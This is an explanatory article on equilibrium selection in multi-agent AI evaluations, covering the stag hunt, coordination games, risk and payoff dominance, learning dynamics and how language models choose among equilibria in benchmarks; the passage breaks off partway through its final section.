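# Equilibrium selection in evaluations of interacting AI agents

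## How one test can have several stable outcomes

Equilibrium selection is the question of which equilibrium a group of decision-makers reaches, or which one an analyst should assume, when a situation has several. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. For example, drivers could all keep left or all keep right. Either arrangement is stable once everyone follows it, and nothing about roads or cars determines which one a country adopts. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It applies equally to AI agents, which are programs that act in pursuit of a goal, whether they are driven by a language model or have learned by trial and error from a numerical reward (reinforcement learning).

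An agent working alone may have several best plans, but by definition they all score the same, so it hardly matters which one a test records. With two or more agents it can matter, because the stable outcomes may score differently. The economist Mailath (1998) wrote that the equilibria of a competitive economy nearly always share features such as efficiency, while those of games "often have dramatically different properties".

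In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) write that today's AI systems are "developed and tested in isolation" although they will soon interact with one another. The first failure mode they describe, miscoordination, includes cases where agents perform well alone but fail together because their strategies are incompatible. The report also covers topics beyond equilibrium selection, including collusion, security and errors that spread through networks.

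### Games, strategies and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a rule that assigns each player a number, called the payoff, for every combination of strategies. In an AI test, the payoff is usually the reward or score that the designer wants the agent to pursue.

A pure strategy is a plan that fixes what a player does in every situation that could come up in the game. With a mixed strategy, the player assigns a probability to each pure strategy and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The payoff of a mixed strategy is the average of the pure strategies' payoffs, weighted by their probabilities.

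Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined an equilibrium point as a combination in which each player's strategy earns that player the most it can while the others' strategies stay fixed. Write uᵢ for player i's payoff, s\*ᵢ for its strategy and s\*₋ᵢ for everyone else's. Then s\* is a Nash equilibrium if

uᵢ(s\*ᵢ, s\*₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s\*₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative strategy sᵢ.

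In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Two players might still gain by changing together, so an equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it.

Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. A game can have more than one, and several of the small examples in the same paper have two or three. He also derived a condition that makes mixed equilibria easy to find. In equilibrium, a player puts probability only on pure strategies that tie for the highest expected payoff, because dropping a worse one would raise the player's expected payoff.

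### The stag hunt

In Rousseau's story, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but a hare runs past within reach of one. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, turned this into a two-player game. A player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does. If both hunt stag, each gets 4, but a player who hunts stag alone gets 0. The table lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
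|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunt hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both hunt stag, each gets 4, and a hunter who switched alone would get 3, so neither has reason to switch. If both hunt hare, each gets 3, and a hunter who switched alone would get 0. Both combinations are therefore equilibria. If one hunts stag and the other hare, they are not in equilibrium, because the stag hunter would get 3 by switching to hare.

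There is also a mixed equilibrium. Let p be the probability that the partner hunts stag. The expected payoff is 4p from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare. A hunter will randomize only if the two are equal, so 4p = 3 and p = 3/4. By symmetry, both hunt stag with probability 3/4. There are no other equilibria, because the only best reply is to hunt stag for certain if p is above 3/4 and hare for certain if p is below 3/4, and those replies lead back to the two pure equilibria.

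| Equilibrium | Total payoff | Stag rate |
|---|---|---|
| All stag | 8 | 1 |
| All hare | 6 | 0 |
| Each hunts stag with probability 3/4 | 6 | 0.75 |

The stag rate is the share of choices that are stag. The total of 6 in the last row is a weighted average of three outcomes. Both hunters choose stag 9 times in 16 (total 8), exactly one does 6 times in 16 (total 3), and neither does once in 16 (total 6). The hunters choose stag most of the time, but on average they earn no more than if they never chose it.

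The mixed equilibrium meets the definition but is unstable. If one hunter becomes slightly more likely to choose stag, the other does best by always choosing stag. Learning agents mostly move away from this equilibrium, as one might expect, but there are apparent exceptions. In the simulated stag hunt of *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), most pairings ended in all stag, but the AI agents in repeated play drifted to a half-and-half mix, which the study counts as an equilibrium of its own version of the game. The agents' learned estimates of the two actions' values were equal, as the tie condition requires. But agents that had failed to learn a difference between the actions might look much the same, so this is weak evidence for the mixed equilibrium.

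Both hunters know the payoffs, but each hunter's best choice depends on what the other does. Skyrms points out that a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare will choose hare, which yields 3, while stag yields 2 on average. In that sense, all hare is the safer (risk-dominant) equilibrium, although all stag gives both hunters a higher payoff. Skyrms says that reaching all stag takes a measure of trust.

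### What the evaluation reports

The metric is the number an evaluation reports, such as total payoff or the share of cooperative actions. When agents reach an equilibrium e, the metric's value, m(e), depends on which equilibrium it is. The equilibrium range is the span from the smallest to the largest m(e) across all equilibria the evaluator considers plausible. In an early version of this idea, Nash defined a player's upper and lower values as the highest and lowest payoffs the player gets at any equilibrium. He said that the game has a value for that player only when the two are equal.

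In the stag hunt, total payoff ranges from 6 to 8 across the equilibria, and the stag rate ranges from 0 to 1. Discarding the mixed equilibrium as too fragile changes neither range. The choice of metric matters more. Average total payoff is the same at all hare and at the mixed equilibrium, but the stag rate differs. If the question is only whether the pair earns at least 6 on average, the answer is yes at all three equilibria. So having several equilibria is an objection to a test's result only if the metric differs between them by enough to affect the decision being made.

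Some analysts need one number per game, so they adopt a selection rule, which picks one equilibrium or gives each a probability. *General Social Agents* (2025) does this to compare AI and human play with equilibrium predictions across a large collection of games. Many of the games have several symmetric equilibria (ones in which all players use the same strategy), and the paper acknowledges that there is no generally accepted criterion for choosing among them. It uses a slightly modified version of a procedure that the game theorists Harsanyi and Selten published in 1988, which eliminates candidates in stages until one remains. This gives a single prediction for each of 1,487 games. Whether agents would reach the selected equilibrium is a separate empirical question, and a poor match between play and prediction could mean that they reached a different one.

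### Averages that describe no run

A run is one complete play of the test, from its starting conditions to its end. Suppose that in 100 runs of the stag hunt, 40 end with both agents on stag and 60 with both on hare. The mean stag rate is 0.4 and the mean total payoff is 6.8, but no run had either value, and no equilibrium has a stag rate of 0.4. A careful evaluator would add a confidence interval, roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for the stag rate, and could narrow it with more runs, but the mean would still not describe what any pair of agents did.

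The mean is useful only for predicting the average over many further runs, and only if the split between stag and hare stays at 40 to 60. That split depends on how the runs began and how the agents adjusted. Someone who deploys one pair of agents will get one of the two outcomes rather than the mean.

Ordinary noise, by contrast, scatters runs around a single average. Suppose each run lasts 100 rounds and each agent independently hunts stag with probability 3/4 in every round. The runs' stag rates will cluster around 0.75, nearly all of them between about 0.69 and 0.81. The mean then describes a typical run fairly well, and extra runs make it more accurate. A histogram of the stag rates can distinguish the two situations, since ordinary noise produces one hump and two stable outcomes produce a spike at each end.

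A mean of 0.4 could also come from agents that have not reached an equilibrium. If each agent independently hunts stag with probability 0.4, the two choose differently in 48% of rounds and their total payoff averages 4.88. That is well below the 6.8 of the split runs and also below the bottom of the equilibrium range. Each agent averages 2.44 and would earn 3 if it alone switched to always hunting hare, so the pair is not in equilibrium. The equilibrium range bounds the metric only for agents that reach an equilibrium.

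*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), which deals with several reinforcement-learning agents trained together, notes that a Nash equilibrium can be hard to reach in practice. It gives the usual relaxation, the ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than a small amount ε by changing its strategy alone. Two hunters who each choose stag with probability 0.74 are close to the mixed equilibrium, since either could gain at most 0.03 by such a change. In the pair at 0.4, either could gain 0.56, which is a lot in a game where the payoffs at stake are 3 and 4.

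Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that no adjustment process meeting a minimal set of requirements can be relied on to lead to the Nash equilibria in every game. This is a deeper obstacle than slow learning. They conclude that Nash equilibria give a fundamentally incomplete description of how agents may behave in the long run.

An evaluator should therefore score whether a run reached an equilibrium separately from which equilibrium it reached. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) does this for groups of four language-model agents playing an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen. Each agent chooses between two actions, which gives 16 possible combinations. The scoring first checks the payoff table to see whether the chosen combination is an equilibrium, then labels it as green,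 a tragedy of the commons or something else. In the 12 scenarios where the tragedy was an equilibrium and the green outcome was not, Llama-8B and Mistral-7B reached no equilibrium in any run, under any of four ways of presenting the task. If the scoring had only counted green choices, a reader could easily have mistaken the resulting figure for a stable outcome. Both models are small and now old, so this result may not hold for current ones. The figures on which equilibrium the agents "select" also need care, because only one of the two named outcomes is an equilibrium in each scenario, and pooling the scenarios compares different games.

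### When one outcome is a safe assumption

For agents that do reach equilibrium, the simplest case with only one possible outcome is a game in which every player has a dominant strategy, one that has a higher payoff than any alternative whatever the others do. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example. With the payoffs that Skyrms uses, a player who defects gets 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the other defects. Defecting is better in both cases, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. This is guaranteed only when the game is played once. Skyrms also shows that if each round has a 0.6 probability of being followed by another, the choice between always defecting and cooperating until the other defects becomes a stag hunt.

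The advantage has to be strict to guarantee a single equilibrium. In one of Nash's examples, two players get 1 each if both choose A and nothing otherwise. A is never worse than B, but both choosing B is also an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by switching alone. Nash lists this second equilibrium as an example of instability.

Some games have a unique equilibrium even though no player has a dominant strategy. The analyst then has to prove uniqueness, which can take work. Nash did this for a simplified three-player poker game. He eliminated strategies that are always worse than some other, which made further strategies inferior for the remaining players. He then ruled out others by contradiction and solved the remaining equations. They had one solution, worth −0.147, −0.096 and 0.243 to the three players in order of play.

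A two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, may have many equilibria, but they all give the same payoffs. Let v(x, y) be the first player's payoff, which the second player wants to make small, and suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. Since x is a best reply to y, v(x, y) ≥ v(x′, y). Since y′ is a best reply to x′, v(x′, y) ≥ v(x′, y′). So the first equilibrium gives the first player at least as much as the second. Exchanging the roles of the two equilibria gives the reverse inequalities, so all these payoffs are equal. It also follows that (x′, y) and (x, y′) are equilibria, so players who take their strategies from different equilibria are still in equilibrium, with the same payoffs. Nash called this property interchangeability. Hammond and colleagues conclude that in such games a developer can build an agent without regard to who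 the opponent will be, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain payoff even against a player who departs from equilibrium.

The theorem implies that a player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium, but other metrics can differ. If two actions are exact duplicates, an equilibrium can split the probability between them in any way, so a metric that counts only one of them will vary. Outside zero-sum games, even interchangeable equilibria can have different payoffs. Nash gives a game in which each player's payoff depends only on what the other does. Every combination of strategies is then an equilibrium and all are interchangeable, but a player's payoff can be anything from 0 to 1.

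The theorem also concerns full equilibria, but software often finds only local ones, where no agent gains from a small change of plan but one might gain from a large change. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) shows a pursuer and an evader reaching different solutions when they plan separately, even though a chase seems purely competitive. The pursuer's solution has the evader turning right at the boundary, while the evader's own solution has it turning left. The paper proposes that each agent repeat the planning step several times so that it considers more than one possible equilibrium.

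### Coordination games and Battle of the Sexes

Outside the safe cases, combining halves of different equilibria can be costly. In a pure coordination game the players want only to match. Nash's version pays each player 1 if they choose the same action and −10 if they don't. Both on A and both on B are equilibria with a total payoff of 2, and an evaluator who looked only at these would find a range of zero width. But an agent that has settled on A and meets one that has settled on B gets −10. (In the third equilibrium both choose at random with equal odds, and each averages −4.5.)

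Whether a test can reveal that loss depends on which agents it pairs. Self-play pairs an agent with copies of itself, while cross-play pairs agents that were built or trained separately. Copies will often share a convention, which is one of several workable ways to coordinate that a group has come to share, but separately trained agents may not. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this with two copies of GPT-3.5, one trained on the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and the other on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Each rule works well among drivers who share it, but together the two specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 before this training. The experimenters created the conflict deliberately, so this failure rate is not an estimate of how often deployed systems will clash in this way.

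Battle of the Sexes adds a conflict of interest. The usual story has a couple who want to spend the evening together and prefer different events. One of Nash's examples has the same structure:

| | Second player picks A | Second player picks B |
|---|---|---|
| First player picks A | 1, 2 | −1, −4 |
| First player picks B | −4, −1 | 2, 1 |

Both agents choosing A and both choosing B are again equilibria, and the payoffs total 3 in each, but a different agent gets the larger share. An evaluator who reports total payoff can ignore this difference. One who ranks the agents by their own payoffs will rank first whichever agent got its preferred outcome, and will reverse the ranking if the next run reaches the other equilibrium. The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which the first agent picks A with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 3/8. Each agent's expected payoff is then −0.25,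 which is less than it would get in its less preferred pure equilibrium.

This game has no solution under Nash's 1951 theory because its equilibria are not interchangeable. Nash added that in empirical tests both players tended to pick A. A possible reason is that A has the higher average payoff for a player who doesn't know what the other will do and treats the other's two actions as equally likely. The first player averages 0 from A and −1 from B, and the second averages 0.5 from A and −1.5 from B.

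## What decides which equilibrium agents reach

A game's payoffs determine which equilibria exist, but often not which one agents will reach. Some game theorists compare the equilibria and look for a property that would lead sensible players to one of them. Others describe how players adjust their behaviour over time and work out where the adjustment ends. These approaches give conflicting answers in the stag hunt, where hunting hare yields 3 for certain and hunting stag yields 4 if the others also hunt stag and 0 otherwise.

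### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player at least as much as any other equilibrium does. In the stag hunt this is all stag, which gives each hunter 4 instead of 3. We might expect hunters to reach it because both can see that it is better for both, so each can expect the other to aim for it. But a hunter may still doubt that the partner will risk hunting stag. Payoff dominance also doesn't select an equilibrium in Battle of the Sexes, because the players disagree about which one is best.

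Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 book also defined risk dominance, which compares what a player loses by being the only one to leave each equilibrium. If both hunters are hunting stag, one who switches to hare gets 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1. If both are hunting hare, one who switches to stag gets 0 instead of 3, a loss of 3. Multiplying the two players' losses gives 1 × 1 = 1 for all stag and 3 × 3 = 9 for all hare. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product, in this case all hare.

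When both players face the same payoffs, this is equivalent to asking what a player would do if the other were equally likely to choose either action. The product matters when their payoffs differ. In Nash's version of Battle of the Sexes, the players would lose 5 and 6 by leaving the equilibrium at A, and 3 and 2 by leaving the one at B. The products are 30 and 6, so A is risk-dominant, which fits Nash's remark that players tended to pick A.

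Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority, so their theory selects the equilibrium in which everyone hunts stag. In 1995, Harsanyi instead took risk dominance as the relevant criterion.

### Focal points

Schelling argued in 1960 that people who cannot talk to each other may still coordinate on an option that stands out, called a focal point, even if nothing in the payoffs distinguishes it. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden tested the idea in 1990 by asking people to name a year or an English city. People who gave the first answer that came to mind often named their birth year or home town. When people would earn money for matching an anonymous partner, most chose 1990 and London. All matches paid the same, so neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance could have predicted these choices.

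In the stag hunt, the payoffs can outweigh a focal point. Two hunters from a village that always hunts stag may each expect the other to choose stag, but stag is the best reply only if each is more than 75% confident of this. A custom of hunting hare can guide the choice with less confidence, because hare is the better choice once a hunter thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the partner will choose it.

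The theory's weakness is that it has no formula for what stands out, which depends on labels and on what the players have in common. Hammond and colleagues trained two GPT-3.5 models on opposite driving rules, and each model had a different obvious choice.

### Starting points and basins of attraction

Another approach is to track how agents adjust over time. In a large population of hunters who meet in random pairs, each hunter occasionally switches to its best reply, the action with the higher payoff against the current population. The threshold is 3/4, the same as with a single partner. If more than 3/4 of the population hunts stag, the rest switch to stag over time, and if less than 3/4 does, the population moves to all hare.

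An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. Here the population ends in all stag if the share playing stag starts above 3/4, and in all hare if it starts below 3/4. If every starting share is equally likely, the population ends in all hare three times in four. That figure depends on how an evaluator chooses the starting shares. If at least 80% of the population always starts on stag, it will always end in all stag.

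The basins also depend on how agents adjust. Suppose only two hunters start with independent probabilities p and q of choosing stag, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If they take turns switching to a best reply, they both end up choosing stag one time in four, as before. If they switch at the same time, they may never reach an equilibrium. In 3/8 of cases, one hunter starts above 3/4 and the other below. The first then chooses hare while the second chooses stag, and they keep swapping actions forever.

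Gradual learning moves the boundary again. Suppose the hunters choose stag with probabilities p and q, and each changes its probability at a rate equal to stag's current expected payoff advantage over hare. Then p changes at the rate 4q − 3 and q at the rate 4p − 3. Both hunters end up always choosing stag only if p + q starts above 3/2, which is true for 12.5% of starting points.

A third rule comes from Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, give the equations for a smooth version of it. Without exploration (trying actions that currently look worse), these equations reduce to the replicator dynamics of evolutionary biology:

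dp/dt = p(1 − p)(4q − 3)  and  dq/dt = q(1 − q)(4p − 3).

The boundary is now a curve on which p³(1 − p) = q³(1 − q), running through the point where both probabilities are 3/4. The stag side covers 3/4 − 3π/16 of the square of starting points, or about 16%. So for the same game and the same distribution of starting points, the chance of ending in stag is 25%, 16% or 12.5%, depending on the learning rule.

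### Rare mistakes and the long run

If agents occasionally make mistakes, a group can move from one equilibrium to another. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a finite population that shifts towards whichever strategy currently does better, with random errors ("mutations") possible in every period. Young published a related model in the same year. The errors mean that the population will eventually leave any equilibrium, so over a long enough period, the equilibrium where it spends most of its time doesn't depend on where it started.

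In the stag hunt, how often a population leaves each equilibrium depends on how many errors it takes to cross the boundary between them. In a large population where everyone plays stag, about 25% must switch to hare by mistake before hare becomes the best reply for everyone, while leaving all hare requires about 75% to switch to stag. If each agent errs independently with a small probability ε, the chance of k errors at once shrinks roughly like εᵏ, so the population escapes from hare far less often than from stag. As ε approaches zero, the share of time it spends in all hare approaches one.

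An equilibrium is stochastically stable if play still spends a positive share of the time there in this limit. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) gives a more general form of the comparison. It measures how fast the probability of each departure from normal adjustment shrinks as the noise does, then compares equilibria by the way out of each whose probability shrinks most slowly. In games with two players and two actions, stochastic stability usually agrees with risk dominance. According to the review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, this link holds under rather wide assumptions about how players adjust.

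But reaching the long-run outcome can take a very long time. Suppose 100 agents all choose a best reply to the previous round, and each errs with probability 5%. The group leaves all stag only if at least 26 agents err in the same round, which happens about once in 370 billion rounds, and it leaves all hare only if at least 76 do, which takes more than 10⁷⁶ rounds on average. A group that starts in all stag will eventually move to all hare, as the theory predicts, but it would almost certainly still be in all stag at the end of any test or deployment.

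Group size has a large effect. With 10 agents and the same error rate, three simultaneous errors are enough to move the group from all stag to all hare, and this happens about once in 87 rounds. Moving back takes eight simultaneous errors, which happens about once in 620 million rounds. A test of a few hundred rounds would probably include the move to hare but not the move back.

*Coalitional stochastic stability* recounts that the economist Ellison made the general point about waiting times in 1993. Later work found that the wait can be shorter when a population can move from one equilibrium to another in a series of small steps. An evaluator who uses a long-run prediction should therefore estimate both which equilibrium the agents will reach and how long they will take to reach it.

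### Noisy choice and the logit path

In the models above, an agent usually picks the best action and occasionally errs. A quantal response equilibrium instead assumes that agents choose better actions more often, with costly errors less likely than cheap ones. In its usual (logit) form, the probability of action i is

pᵢ = exp(rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/T),

where rᵢ is the action's expected payoff given what the others do. T is a temperature that controls the noise. Machine-learning researchers call this formula a softmax. When T is very large, agents choose almost uniformly at random, and as T approaches zero they almost always choose the best action. The agents are in equilibrium when all their probabilities satisfy the equation together.

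In the stag hunt, both hunters choose stag with the same probability p, which satisfies

p = 1 / (1 + exp((3 − 4p)/T)).

One can start from uniform play and gradually lower the temperature. At p = 1/2, the expected payoff is 2 for stag and 3 for hare, so a slightly less noisy hunter chooses hare more often. This makes stag less attractive to the other hunter, and p falls further.

| Temperature T | Probability of stag on the path |
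|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 |

As the temperature T falls toward zero, the path from uniform play approaches all hare. Below a temperature of about 0.28, the logit equation has two more solutions, which the path never connects to. One approaches all stag as T falls, and the other approaches the mixed equilibrium. Since the equation alone allows all three solutions, the selection of hare comes from the decision to start at random play and follow the path continuously. Some rating systems for AI models use the same procedure.

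### How learning algorithms select

Many Q-learning agents also use the softmax formula to explore, with each action's estimated reward in place of rᵢ and the exploration rate as T. Leonardos and colleagues show that the rest points of this kind of learning where every agent sometimes tries each of its actions are exactly the quantal response equilibria. This holds in any game of the kind they study, including the stag hunt.

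Exploration can move a pair of agents from stag to hare. Below a temperature of 0.28, two agents that start close enough to all stag will stay near it. Above 0.28, the only rest point is on the hare side, so the same two agents drift away from stag. If exploration starts high and falls slowly, they will reach hare early and stay there as exploration declines. An evaluator who changes the exploration schedule may therefore change the equilibrium, even if the game and the starting policies stay the same.

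Leonardos and colleagues prove that learning leads to a single outcome in one class of games. These are networks in which agents play two-player games with their neighbours and the weighted payoffs of all agents always sum to zero. With more than two agents, such a network can have several Nash equilibria with different payoffs, which a two-player zero-sum game cannot. But if every agent keeps exploring, Q-learning converges to the same quantal response equilibrium from any start in which every action has some probability. The proof cannot extend to coordination games, because the stag hunt has more than one such equilibrium at low temperature.

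Agents' attitudes to gains and losses can matter too. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* simulated a stag hunt that pays each player 3 if both hunt stag and 1 if both hunt hare. If only one hunts hare, that player gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A player loses 1 by leaving either pure equilibrium alone, so risk dominance favours neither. Two ordinary Q-learners without memory of earlier rounds still ended up both hunting hare. Their chance of taking a random action fell from 0.3 towards 0.01 during training, but the experiments did not vary this schedule separately, so it is unclear whether exploration caused the result.

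The same simulations included learners based on prospect theory, a model of human choice in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give losses more weight. Two such learners settled on always hunting stag when the reference point followed their own recent payoffs or their partner's. When it came from their learned estimates of future reward, they settled on an even mix of stag and hare. By then, prospect-theory weighting changed their chosen action only about 0.4% of the time, so its role in the result is uncertain. A third type of agent did not learn. It assumed that its partner would reply optimally to whatever it chose, so it compared a payoff of 3 for stag with 1 for hare and always hunted stag.

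Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) measured selection more directly in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*. They studied policy-gradient learning, in which each agent repeatedly adjusts its policy in the direction that raises its own expected reward. Earlier work had shown that such agents converge to a stable equilibrium if they start close enough to it. Shcherbinin and colleagues examined how likely the agents are to get that close. The experimenter first chooses the target equilibria, such as those with the highest payoff. The basin-entry probability is the chance that, after a fixed number of updates, the agents are inside a region from which ordinary policy gradient converges to a target.

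The researchers compared ordinary policy gradient with Meta-MAPG, an existing method that adds two corrections. The own-learning correction accounts for how an agent's present policy affects its own later updates, and the peer-learning correction accounts for its effect on the other agents' updates. On a 21 × 21 grid of starting probabilities in the stag hunt, 27.0% of starts ended in cooperation with ordinary policy gradient and 42.6% with Meta-MAPG. To see which correction caused the increase, the researchers also ran each one alone, using 100 matched random seeds per method. They made the same comparison in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

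| Method | Stag hunt: cooperative runs (95% interval) | Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperative runs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% (19–36) | 8% (4–15) |
| Own-learning correction only | 27% (19–36) | 8% (4–15) |
| Peer-learning correction only | 42% (33–52) | 32% (24–42) |
| Both corrections | 42% (33–52) | 37% (28–47) |

The peer-learning correction produces essentially all of the gain. The intervals for the stag hunt overlap slightly, but the grid gives stronger evidence. At 72 of the grid's 441 starting points, Meta-MAPG usually succeeded and ordinary policy gradient usually failed, and the reverse never happened. Larger updates don't explain the difference, because ordinary policy gradient reached only 27.2% even with its step size scaled up to match.

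The experimenter chooses the strength of the correction. Raising it from 0 to 5 increased the cooperative share from 29.8% to 62.8%. A figure such as "27% of starts end in stag" therefore depends on the learning method and the set of starting points as much as on the game.

The evidence that the effect holds in larger systems is weaker. Shcherbinin and colleagues prove that a small correction enlarges the region of attraction around a target equilibrium if the correction points towards that equilibrium in the area close to it. They cannot guarantee that this condition holds in a given game, and they checked it only indirectly, in the stag hunt. They also trained neural networks on a cooking game in which two cooks on opposite sides of a counter must work together. The median return was zero for every method. The peer-only version had the highest mean, 4.77, but almost all of that came from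 one of its 25 runs, which scored 117.

Other researchers steer the search for new strategies towards equilibria with higher welfare. Nguyen, Gu and Wellman (2025), in *Explicit Exploration for High-Welfare Equilibria in Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a modified version of a method that solves complex games by repeatedly training new strategies and adding them to a model of the game. This is useful for finding out what agents could achieve together, but it is poor evidence of what they would reach without steering.

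### Whether theory can supply one prediction

An evaluator might still hope to avoid all this by adopting one theory and reporting the equilibrium it selects. In some games the choice of theory hardly matters. If hare paid 1 instead of 3, the boundary would lie at a stag share of 1/4, and the main theories would all favour stag:

| Selection rule | Hare pays 3 | Hare pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff dominance | Stag | Stag |
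| Risk dominance | Hare | Stag |
| Best reply from a uniformly drawn share | Hare in 3/4 of cases | Stag in 3/4 of cases |
| Rare, equally likely errors | Hare | Stag |
| Logit path from uniform play | Hare | Stag |

When the payoff for hunting hare is above 2, payoff dominance selects a different equilibrium from the other criteria. Even when that payoff is below 2, best-reply dynamics lead a population to hare if it starts with few enough stag hunters.

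The prediction from stochastic stability depends on agents' error rates, although it looks like the best candidate for a general prediction because it doesn't depend on the starting point. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, proved that if error rates can vary with the state of the population, suitable small rates can produce any long-run outcome that was possible without errors. Their example is a coordination game that gives each player 8 in one equilibrium and 6 in the other, which is risk-dominant. With equal error rates, the population spends nearly all its time at 6. But agents who already earn the highest payoff in the game have little reason to experiment, and if errors are rare enough at 8 compared with those at 6, the population spends nearly all its time at 8 instead.

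The same reasoning applies to the stag hunt. Let the error rate be ε in the basin of all hare and εᵃ in the basin of all stag. Leaving stag takes a third as many errors as leaving hare, so a large population spends almost all its time at all stag as ε approaches zero if a is greater than 3. With ε at 0.1, for example, the error rate near stag would have to be below 0.001. Bergin and Lipman object that nobody can justify assuming equal error rates without a model of why agents make errors. They don't claim that real error rates differ in this particular way.

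The way agents meet can also reverse the result. *Equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching of players* models agents who each meet one random partner per round and then all copy the action with the higher average payoff. If all of them hunt hare, but two choose stag by mistake and happen to meet, those two earn 4 each and everyone copies them, so two errors are enough to leave hare, however large the group. With the stag hunt's payoffs and fewer than five agents, one error is enough to leave stag, and hare is favoured. With more than ten agents, leaving stag takes at least three errors, and stag is favoured.

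That last result requires the error rate to become very small while the group size stays fixed. *Long-run behavior of games with many players* considers a version in which only one agent revises at a time. If the error rate is low but fixed, a large enough population mostly plays the risk-dominant action, which here is hare. Lowering the error rate for that population returns it to the efficient action.

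A theory can give a single prediction once it specifies the starting point, the adjustment rule, the pattern of errors and the time available. An evaluator can measure some of these for AI agents. For example, they can start a group with every agent playing stag, then again with every agent playing hare, and count how often agents deviate in each case. They can then check whether enough agents could plausibly deviate together to move the group to the other equilibrium within the period that matters.

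## How prompts and information change the outcome for language models

An evaluator can set a simple learning agent's initial probability of hunting stag to any value. A language model has no such setting, and its first choice depends on the prompt. The prompt describes the situation and lists the options in some order, and it may also assign a role, show past results or report what others have done. Any of these can change what the model predicts the other player will do or which option stands out. Two evaluators who describe the same payoffs differently may therefore get different equilibria from the same model.

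### Which equilibrium models choose in stag hunts

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 stories about high-stakes decisions, such as whether to limit autonomous weapons. They took the risks in the stories from a public catalogue and had GPT-5.1 write each story to fit one of six two-player, two-action games. Each model read every story once from each player's side, choosing an action both times without seeing its other answer. On average, a model's two choices gave the highest total payoff in 61% of stories.

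That average is little evidence of equilibrium selection, because the score separates a better equilibrium from a worse one only in the 317 stag hunts. In the 490 Prisoner's Dilemma stories, the highest total comes from mutual cooperation, which is not an equilibrium. The same is true of most of the 379 stories based on Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each does best by going straight if the other swerves and swerving if not. In pure coordination and Battle of the Sexes, players earn full marks for matching on either option.

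The benchmark also records how often the two choices form any pure equilibrium. Subtracting the stag score from that figure gives the share of stories in which both players chose hare:

| Model | Both stag | Both hare | Mismatch or unusable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 3% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 19% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 42% | 27% |
| Average of 15 models | 57% | 19% | 24% |

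GPT-5.2 reached all hare more often than all stag. Gemini 3 Flash almost never reached all hare, and its failures were mostly mismatches. Newer models have replaced all three, so these scores show how much models can differ but not how current ones behave.

The story mostly determines the outcome, so GPT-5.2's score of 31% isn't the chance that a pair of its copies will hunt stag in any given story. Cobben and colleagues reran 13 of the models five times on 278 stories from all six games, and on average 92% of the runs on a story agreed with its most common result. (For five tosses of a fair coin, the average would be 69%.) The stag hunt results also suggest this. GPT-5.2 chose stag about 45% of the time, so if its two choices in each story were unrelated, they would differ in about half the stories, but they differed in at most 27%. A different collection of stories could therefore produce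 a quite different score from the same model.

Some of the variation between stories may be reasonable, because hunting stag is riskier in some than in others. The stories describe payoffs in words, and the ranking of the outcomes doesn't determine how confident a hunter must be that the partner will hunt stag. Suppose the payoffs are 10 if both hunt stag, 9 if both hunt hare, 8 for hunting hare while the other hunts stag, and 0 for hunting stag alone. Stag is the better choice only if the partner is more than 82% likely to hunt it. With payoffs of 10, 4, 3 and 2, in the same order, the threshold is 22%. Both sets fit the benchmark's definition of a stag hunt. The benchmark describes mutual safety, where both hunt hare, as the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is correct for the first set and wrong for the second.

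### Option order and bare payoffs

With numerical payoffs added, the models matched in about 85% of the pure coordination stories, compared with 50% for two players choosing at random. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose "Alpha" over "Beta" because that name came first in the alphabet and in the story, which is a sensible focal point if the other player reads the options in the same order.

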